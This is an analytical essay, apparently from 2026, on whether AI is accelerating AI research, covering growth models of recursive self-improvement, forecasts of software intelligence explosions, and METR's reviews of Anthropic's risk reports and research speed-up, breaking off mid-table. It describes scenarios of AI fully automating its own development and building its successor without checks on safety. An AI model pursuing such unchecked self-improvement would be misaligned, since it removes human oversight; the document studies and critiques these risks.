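Suppose a company spends 30% of its compute on customers and 70% on research, then moves ten percentage points from research to customers. Greenblatt's formula implies that its algorithms would improve about 7% more slowly. The company could do a third more work for customers, which at the same price would bring in another $5.4 billion, based on Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026. That would be enough to buy 60% more compute. Even if the extra work sold for only a sixth of the usual price, the company could soon buy back as much compute as it had taken from research.

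A company that cares only about research may therefore do best by serving customers first, but only if it can buy more chips. Todd thought in the spring that there was too little compute available for Anthropic to keep growing as it had. If chip factories and power stations can't keep up with demand, money buys fewer chips than assumed here, and each chip used to serve customers leaves one fewer for research. There may also be too few customers willing to pay a reasonable price for the additional work.

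Competition gives companies another reason to favour research. A model that stops improving loses its lead, and customers are willing to pay less for it as rival models improve. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On this view, much of Anthropic's research spending protects its existing revenue.

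### When a company might keep its best tool to itself

An AI company can sell a coding tool and still use it internally, because software doesn't get used up. The company has a financial reason to keep the tool to itself only if selling it helps competitors or uses compute that is worth more in research.

Competitors can buy a coding tool and use it to speed up their own research, and they may find ways to train their models on its answers. In the earlier example, if selling the tool helped a rival reach a success rate of 65% instead of 60%, the highest price the seller could charge would fall from $45 to $25. The more the tool speeds up research, the more a rival gains from it. Suppose six months of sales would earn a company $10 billion but bring rivals three months closer, and each month of lead is worth $4 billion. The company would then lose a net $2 billion by selling.

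The company could instead use the tool to make products that compete with its customers' products. Anthropic has done something like this with a model that it also sells. After it introduced Claude for Legal, which reviews contracts, its competitor Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to Sacra, which cites Forbes. An AI company that enters more of its customers' markets may earn more there but lose sales of its models.

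Not all restrictions on access are meant to deprive rivals of a coding tool. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it sells Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model with different safeguards, much more widely.

The case for secrecy would be stronger if internal use made research several times as fast. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This is weak evidence of the size of the benefit, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

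As long as several companies have tools of similar quality, a company gains little by keeping its own secret. Customers would buy from a competitor, who would then have more money for chips, and rivals' researchers would have a tool nearly as good. A company with a long lead could gain more from secrecy, but it could also charge the highest prices if it sold the tool. It might compromise by using each new model internally for a few weeks or months before selling it. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion for compute in a year, so it could not hold back its best models for much longer than a few months without falling behind on sales or asking investors to make up the difference.

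## Whether the feedback strengthens or fades

Uplift describes how much AI speeds up research at one moment, and a high uplift doesn't mean progress will keep getting faster. Suppose a coding tool makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and every later tool does the same. Progress is faster but doesn't accelerate further. It keeps accelerating only if better algorithms lead to tools that speed up research more than the last ones did, by enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

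A one-time gain can matter a great deal if it is large. In an example from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI makes research ten times as fast and then has no further effect on its speed. The world would still have to cope with a decade's worth of progress every year.

### A small model of the loop

Let A be the efficiency of a company's algorithms and U its researcher uplift, both set to 1 at the start. If staff and compute stay the same,

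growth rate of A = starting rate × U^a × A^(−d)

where a is labour's weight in research and d measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Greenblatt's figure for a is 0.55. The value of d here is only an illustration, 0.4, which means that each doubling of efficiency makes further growth 24% slower unless researchers speed up.

Now suppose that uplift rises with efficiency as U = A^k. At k = 1, algorithms that are twice as efficient lead to tools that double the uplift. At k = 0.5, algorithms have to become four times as efficient to do that. The formula becomes

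growth rate of A = starting rate × A^(a·k − d)

so growth speeds up only if a·k is greater than d. With these values, k has to be above 0.73. At k = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows growth by 8%, and the loop fades. At k = 1, each doubling speeds growth up by 11%. If algorithms start out improving at a rate of threefold a year, the successive tenfold improvements take this many years:

| k | First tenfold | Second tenfold | Third tenfold |
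|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uplift never rises) | 3.4 | 8.6 | 21.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.73 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Even a feedback loop that fades speeds up progress a lot. At k = 0.5, the third tenfold improvement takes about four years, compared with nearly 22 years with no feedback.

k can't stay constant for a tool that only writes code. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and s is 0.5, the uplift never exceeds 4, however good the tool becomes. Algorithms then improve at most 2.1 times as fast, and the growing difficulty of research cancels this gain once algorithms are about seven times as efficient. The feedback can continue only if AI takes over more and more of the work that isn't coding.

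### Growth from outside the loop

AI companies have not had to rely on the feedback loop, because they have kept adding people and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Such growth can sustain progress even when the loop alone would fade.

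In the small model, compute for experiments has a weight of 0.45. If it grows steadily and a·k is below d, algorithms eventually improve at a steady rate too:

growth rate of A = 0.45 × growth rate of compute / (d − a·k)

If compute triples every year and there is no feedback, algorithmic efficiency doubles 1.8 times a year. With feedback at k = 0.5, it doubles 5.7 times a year, though reaching that rate takes several years. The extra compute improves the algorithms, which raises uplift, which improves the algorithms again by a smaller amount, and so on, until the gains add up to 3.2 times the first one. If compute stopped growing, progress would slow down again.

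Progress can therefore accelerate for years even if the loop can't sustain itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same distinction between the time an improvement takes and the work it takes. It cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort had risen in a range of industries while each unit of effort achieved less. More people working in parallel and better ways to share what they learn can outweigh the extra work each improvement takes for a time.

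Customers and investors pay for much of this growth, but money is not always enough. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to The Economist.

### When AI does all the research

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) analysed what would happen after AI had completely taken over AI research. Their report for Forethought uses the scenario from its interviews, in which 30 fast copies replace each researcher, but keeps compute constant. They use "software" to mean everything other than compute that improves AI, including algorithms, data and scaffolds.

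In this scenario AI supplies all the labour, so twice as much software progress means twice as much labour, and k is 1 by definition. Whether progress accelerates then depends on one number, the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the terms of the small model,

r = λ·a/d

where λ (lambda) is a discount for work done in parallel. With no discount, the illustrative values give an r of 1.4. With Davidson and Houlden's own λ of 0.6, they give 0.8, and the loop fades. It therefore matters whether better software makes AI researchers think faster or only makes it possible to run more of them.

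Davidson and Houlden estimated r by starting from a historical figure and adjusting it five times:

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| In computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also gives smarter models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds, add to the gains | 4 |
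| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The median estimate of r is 1.2, and the range was set at a factor of three in each direction, from 0.4 to 3.6. This gives a probability of about 60% that r is above 1. Most of the adjustments behind the estimate are rough judgements, and a single one can change the conclusion. Without the adjustment for improvements after pretraining, for example, the estimate would be 0.83, which is below 1.

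*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an earlier report by Eth and Davidson, also concluded that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing.

At an r of 1.2, acceleration would be slow, because by Davidson and Houlden's formula each doubling of software would take only 3% less time than the one before. At 3.6 it would take 14% less, and at 0.4 it would take 37% more. Yet they put the chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into one at about 60%. Most of that chance comes from the sudden arrival of so many fast researchers, which they expect to make software improve between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so a year at eight times the speed would equal four years of overall progress. They put the chance of ten years of progress in one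 at only about 20%, since r would have to stay high for longer.

These figures may not hold for tools that still rely on human researchers. With a coding tool, an improvement in software doesn't always produce an equal increase in research labour, so k is below 1 and the feedback can fade even if r is well above 1. The historical figure also counts additional human researchers, who can do every part of the job. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI has done or to check that it is safe. In one version of their simulation, AI's contribution rises gradually from a 10% boost. The results are similar, but that version also ends in full automation.

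Even for full automation, they assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of this value conflict, so it remains uncertain. If it is lower than 1, a fixed supply of compute would slow the feedback loop much sooner.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

*AI 2027* predicted a faster takeoff, with a median forecast of eight months to get from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this much progress would take about six years at recent rates. They think there is about a 20% chance of a takeoff even faster than *AI 2027* forecast.

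The AI Futures Project's later model requires an uplift of about eight to double overall progress. In such a model, large accelerations come only once AI can do nearly all of the research. METR's *Notes* describe a simpler version that Kwa published in February 2026. It has eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

That date may already be too late, since the forecast of time horizons that Cotra had made the month before was outdated within weeks. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

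### The fifteen per cent threshold

Cunningham and Whitfill of METR wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists. They presented it in July 2026 in a METR note of the same name. They avoid the term RSI because some people use it for any feedback and others only for full autonomy. Instead they ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without any growth in staff or compute. In the paper, this happens if

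(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The return to research is the same idea as Forethought's r. The paper sets it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. On past data, algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model by one point. At a return of 1, research effort then also has to rise by 15%, or progress slows. The loop sustains itself if a model that is one point better adds more than 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching models would have had to make Anthropic's research more than 15% more productive.

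The September version of the paper estimates that uplift has actually grown by at most 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, each point multiplied it by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. The fourfold figure is the staff estimate for a different model, Mythos Preview, and is very likely too high.

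Even the 9% treats people's productivity as if it were the whole research effort. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, the loop looks weaker:

| Uplift gained over 16 points | Increase in uplift per point | Increase in research effort per point | How many times stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 5% | 3 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 6% | 3% | 5 |
| 1.55 (Greenblatt) | 3% | 1.5% | 10 |

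The effect may have been larger recently than the average over all 16 points. If uplift rose from 2 to 4 over the last four points, each of those points raised uplift by 19% and research effort by 10%. According to the paper, the effect will probably keep growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI more recently guessed, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The 9% would then be enough, but the 5% would not. Research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

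A loop that passes the threshold can later fall below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed. The paper calls the result a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that ends when the only improvements left are ones AI can't make.

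Some evidence for this comes from NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. METR compared what agents and people achieved for the same money. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding more, at about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers have found that agents still pick only the low-hanging fruit. More agents of the same kind would soon run out of easy improvements. A better model may find harder ones, so the comparison depends on how quickly models improve.

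Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any one of these limits overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, expects AI to keep improving very fast but sees no sudden explosion coming soon. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The economists' method gives the same range for uplifts between 1.55 and 2.5, so the estimate is reasonable for today's tools. Naam also doubts that fully autonomous AI research would lead to runaway progress, but today's loop is weaker evidence about that, because one of the main reasons the loop is weak is that people still do much of the work.

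*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's argument, one premise of which is that AI can automate only short pieces of research, as OpenAI's internal data suggest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that this could change as suddenly as it did in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence and combining ideas from different fields, and because a computer can check many of the results.

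Patel's comparison depends on whether AI research has good automatic tests. The critic Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) offers several such measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also points out that improvements found on narrow tasks often apply more broadly. For example, researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it later worked for writing and images. Patel's answer is good for new training methods but weaker for deciding which abilities to measure. Even for training methods, a clear score may not be enough, since the agents that failed to match SDPO had one to aim at.

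Naam's next premise is that research has diminishing returns, so each increase in capability speeds up research by less than the one before. Few of Naam's opponents deny that ideas get harder to find. Davidson and Houlden's model includes this effect, and so does the small model above, where growth still accelerates at k = 1. Whether the feedback strengthens depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty. Naam's argument is the stronger one for coding tools, because their contribution is limited as long as people do the rest of the work. For AI that can do the whole job, Forethought's range for r doesn't settle the question.

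Because of diminishing returns, Naam also expects faster progress to take exponentially more compute and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Progress can still speed up despite these rising costs if a company's resources grow quickly enough. The harder problem for the feedback loop is that some methods work well only in large training runs. If training compute limits how much better algorithms can help, even very capable AI researchers will eventually stop making progress without more chips.

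The economists suggest a possible way around this. Companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because their training runs were growing. If their compute stayed fixed for years, they would have reason to look for methods that use it better, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how much progress this would bring.

The last premise in Smith's summary is that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating yet. METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that AI caused most of it. Even a steady trend would be weak evidence against the loop, because at k = 1 in the small model, growth speeds up by only 11% each time efficiency doubles. That would be hard to detect in a year or two of noisy data.

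Whether progress appears to accelerate can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at levels of capability that nobody has reached, where it could be stronger or weaker than it is today.

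### How long each turn takes

Each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, because a company has to find an improvement, build it into a model and start using that model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this delay the generation time and shows that it limits how explosive the growth can be.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on computers and make computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, by which time the speed would be infinite. But if a doubling can never take less than three months, for instance because a factory has to make the chips, the growth rate stops rising in the fourth year and stays at 16-fold a year.

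The minimum time an improvement takes varies greatly by kind. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The quick improvements tend to run out soon if the model itself stays the same, so sustained progress depends on the slower ones.

Suppose a company needs three months of research to find improvements for its next model, two months to train it, and one month to test it and get its staff to use it. If a coding tool makes the research twice as fast, the full cycle shrinks from 6 months to 4.5, making it 1.33 times as fast. Even if the research took no time, the cycle would still last three months.

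The company can also shorten training by using some of its efficiency gains to finish sooner instead of training a better model. Davidson and Houlden tested this in a version of their simulation where training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. They estimate that about one in every six software doublings then goes into faster training. The chances of compressing three or ten years of progress into one changed by no more than two percentage points. Retraining therefore seems to slow the loop without stopping it, at least until training runs get so short that some other step takes longer.

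Testing and adoption are harder to speed up with better algorithms because they depend on people. Adoption is fairly quick inside an AI company because its researchers can start using a new model before its release. Customers take longer because they have to change how they work before they spend more, so the money for new chips arrives later than the better tools. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates these two effects and suggests that many of the barriers to wider adoption will not disappear just because models improve.

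If each turn of the loop improves AI by a constant factor, growth would speed up while AI replaces the slow human steps, then settle at a fast but constant rate once the cycle can't get any shorter. AI's capabilities would level off only when they approached the limits of its hardware, data or design. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their cycles take, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shorter cycles would be an early sign that the loop is speeding up.

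## Measurements of AI research speed since 2025

The most detailed evidence on whether AI research has already sped up comes from Anthropic. In 2026 the company surveyed its staff, tracked its models' benchmark scores and let METR look at its internal data. These measurements mostly indicate that progress is faster than it was in 2025, but they differ on how much faster and how much of the change AI caused.

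### The Mythos Preview survey

In a survey described in Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, staff put their productivity gain at about four times, but the company put the gain in overall progress "well short of" two times. These could both be true, because faster researchers still have to share the same chips. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of four makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. That isn't well short of two, so Anthropic presumably either used a formula that gives a lower figure or didn't fully believe the survey.

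Greenblatt complained on Redwood Research's blog that nobody outside Anthropic could tell which. Anthropic hadn't published the question or how long people spent on it. It wrote only that it took the result seriously and that this matched its own experience of the model. Greenblatt's impression was that well-informed employees who had thought about it in detail would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. He would rather hear from such people than from a representative sample, ideally in a survey by an outside organisation.

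In a February risk report, Anthropic cited an earlier survey on the use of Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence that the model couldn't automate research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was flawed. METR's own research had also shown that people are bad at judging their gains from AI. Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no", which moves the result of a 20-person survey by five percentage points.

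METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it based this partly on its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up AI research substantially before then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied heavily on evidence the public can't see, including the survey and Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

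The reported gain also depends on whether the average is a median or a mean. In another Anthropic survey of heavy users of its models, the median gain was 2 and the mean was above 3. A single high answer can produce such a gap. If nine people answer 2 and one answers 15, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.3.

In its April report, Anthropic also discussed its models' benchmark scores, which had begun to rise faster. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and the people involved confirmed in interviews that the AI models of the time hadn't helped significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the advance was secret.

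Anthropic also argued that even if AI had caused the faster trend, an older model would have been responsible, not Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thinks this reasoning is backwards, because if weaker models can speed up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

The size of the effect has consequences for Anthropic's safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles risks from more capable models, defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

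1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The change is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

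METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than the public wording, "less than two". That wording suggested more confidence than the data could support, since no measurement in this field is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

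### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, spent August 12 to October 29, 2026 at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

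The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make in one year the progress that previously took nearly two.

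The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but METR's assumptions about the tasks make a larger difference. An index that combines many benchmarks needs an estimate of how much harder one is than another. Progress looks faster if the hardest benchmarks are rated far above the rest, because a model that solves them then gains more points. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty varies, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models are also approaching full marks on more and more of the benchmarks, so fewer benchmarks can distinguish the newest models.

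When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low on the index, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The choice of estimate matters for the argument about coding tools because an acceleration of 1.4 requires much less help from AI than one of 1.9.

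Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. Later internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9.

A one-time jump in scores and a steeper trend lead to different future gains. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 this year. If one discovery added the extra 9 points, next year's gain will be 10 again, but if research itself has become faster, it will be at least 19. Faster research is more likely, because the internal models' scores kept rising quickly after the jump.

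METR also warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025. This matters because Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, whereas METR used the whole period from March 2024. If scores rose by 10 points a year on average but by 12 in the best sustained stretch, a gain of 19 points in a year would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the threshold's baseline. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The findings make that plausible, but the public evidence isn't enough to establish it.

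### How much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI

METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Some people had suspected in April that Mythos Preview was better mainly because Anthropic had used much more compute to train it. This could still be true of that model, because the low training compute figure that backslashN relayed applies to most of Anthropic's 2026 models but not all.

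METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. That fits Anthropic's April statement that human researchers had made the important advance. METR's 80% refers to October 2026, by which time AI had become the main reason progress was still fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

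AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) stresses METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

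Readers can't properly check either of these judgements, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Cotra, the redacted parts include the reasons for METR's estimate of AI's share.

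METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. But outsiders could have tried other interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

METR disclosed several facts that bear on its independence. Anthropic didn't pay for the work but supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating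 AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might like to hear that a company's research has doubled in speed, though the finding also invites regulation.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra draws a much more dramatic conclusion from METR's assessment than the doubling itself. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Her inference has four steps:

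1. Overall progress is about twice as fast because of AI.
2. Training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
3. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, the uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or between 4 and 9.
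4. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the new pace, each improvement takes more work, so the uplift may now have to be about 10.

The first three steps are close to Greenblatt's formula, which gives 5.3 for doubled progress. The fourth can be tested with the values from the last section's small model, in which algorithms normally improve threefold a year and each doubling of their efficiency slows further progress by 24% unless researchers speed up. Half a year at 2.5 times the normal speed puts the algorithms nine months ahead of where they would have been. To maintain that pace, the uplift then has to rise from 5.3 to 9.6, which is very close to Cotra's figure.

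The inference is therefore sound if its first step is right. But a small change in the first step makes a large difference to the answer. This table applies Greenblatt's formula to METR's range, before any allowance for harder discoveries:

| Speed of overall progress | Uplift if AI caused the whole acceleration | Uplift if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 times | 2.4 | 2.0 |
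| 1.9 times | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 times | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 3 times | 12.4 | 9.3 |

If the estimate that includes all developers is right, AI may only have doubled researchers' speed, which is less than Kwa's estimate from code output. With the same allowance for harder discoveries, AI would need to provide an uplift of about 3, not 10, to cause an acceleration of 1.4 on its own.

An uplift of ten is also hard to get from a tool that mainly writes code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and s is 0.5, even instant coding gives an uplift of only four. For Cotra's figure to be right, AI must already be saving researchers much of their time on planning, debugging and analysis, or plentiful code must replace other work more easily than an s of 0.5 implies.

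Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That requires the uplift to grow extremely fast. In the small model, an uplift of 10 would have to reach 33 after another year just to keep progress at twice its old speed, and about 140 to raise it to four times the old speed.

The staff surveys give a rough idea of how fast uplift might be rising. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about four in March 2026, and in October the average answer in informal polls was about twelve. Taken at face value, these figures imply that uplift tripled in seven months. If it kept tripling every seven months from a starting point of ten, it would be about 66 a year later, and overall progress would be about 2.8 times its old speed. If discoveries get harder only half as fast as the small model assumes, overall progress would be 3.7 times its old speed.

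Either would be a very large change, but not enough to produce superintelligence in a year. Davidson and Houlden estimate that getting from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher would take about six years of progress at recent rates. A year at 3.7 times the old speed would cover less than two thirds of that, even if Anthropic already had the superhuman coder. Cotra's naive forecast could still come true if AI soon took over whole research projects, because the uplift could then rise far more steeply than it has so far. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, which Mowshowitz quotes, is somewhat slower, with Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

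A second test is whether AI progress could sustain itself, which would require each additional point on the capabilities index to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave no clear speed-up, scores at least 16 points lower than the models that Anthropic's staff used in October. If uplift rose from 1 to 10 over 16 points, each point added about 8% to research effort. That is about half the required increase, although it would be enough if algorithms improve as fast as Epoch AI has guessed. Even an uplift of 10 therefore doesn't guarantee that the acceleration will compound.

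### Whether computing power deserves part of the credit

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but argues that AI deserves less than half of the credit. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas ready to test, so each additional chip becomes more valuable to them. A company whose researchers work K times as fast therefore has good reason to give them K times as much compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, the result is

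algorithmic progress = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, the researchers' extra speed accounts for 55% of this gain and the extra compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for everything else.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from compute for experiments. One researcher told METR that people now try far more ideas, and that usually takes more chips. If Tadepalli is right, a much smaller uplift for Anthropic's researchers would be enough to explain the doubling. Algorithms have to improve 2.2 times as fast to account for the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. This requires an uplift of 4.2 if research compute grows only at its old rate, or 2.2, which is close to Kwa's figure, if it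 grows in step with the researchers' speed.

The weak point is the price of chips. Companies will not increase compute K-fold if each additional chip costs more than the last. Let m describe how steeply the cost rises, so that each doubling of compute makes the next chip 2^m times as expensive. If faster research is worth proportionally more to the company, its best choice is

growth in research compute = K^(0.55/(0.55 + m))

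Tadepalli assumes that the price is constant (m = 0), so compute grows K-fold. If the price of an additional chip instead doubles with each doubling of compute (m = 1), AI's share of the acceleration rises from 44% to 62%. The share stays below half only if each doubling raises the price by less than about 15%. The price may well have risen by more than that, since Anthropic paid significantly more than usual for the short-term compute it bought in the third quarter. Tadepalli's argument shows that research compute probably contributed a good deal, but the conclusion that AI contributed less than half depends on the price staying fairly flat.

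The disagreement is also partly about what it means for AI to cause faster progress. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither. In that sense AI caused the whole effect, and METR's 80% could be right. Tadepalli asks how much faster progress would have been if the researchers had sped up but the compute had stayed the same. That question matters more for the future, since a company can't multiply its chips whenever a better model comes out. Tadepalli also concludes that the result favours regulations that restrict research compute.

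### Why estimates for one company ran from 1.5 to 12

During 2026, people published very different figures for the effect of AI on research at Anthropic:

| Date | Estimate | Source | What it describes |
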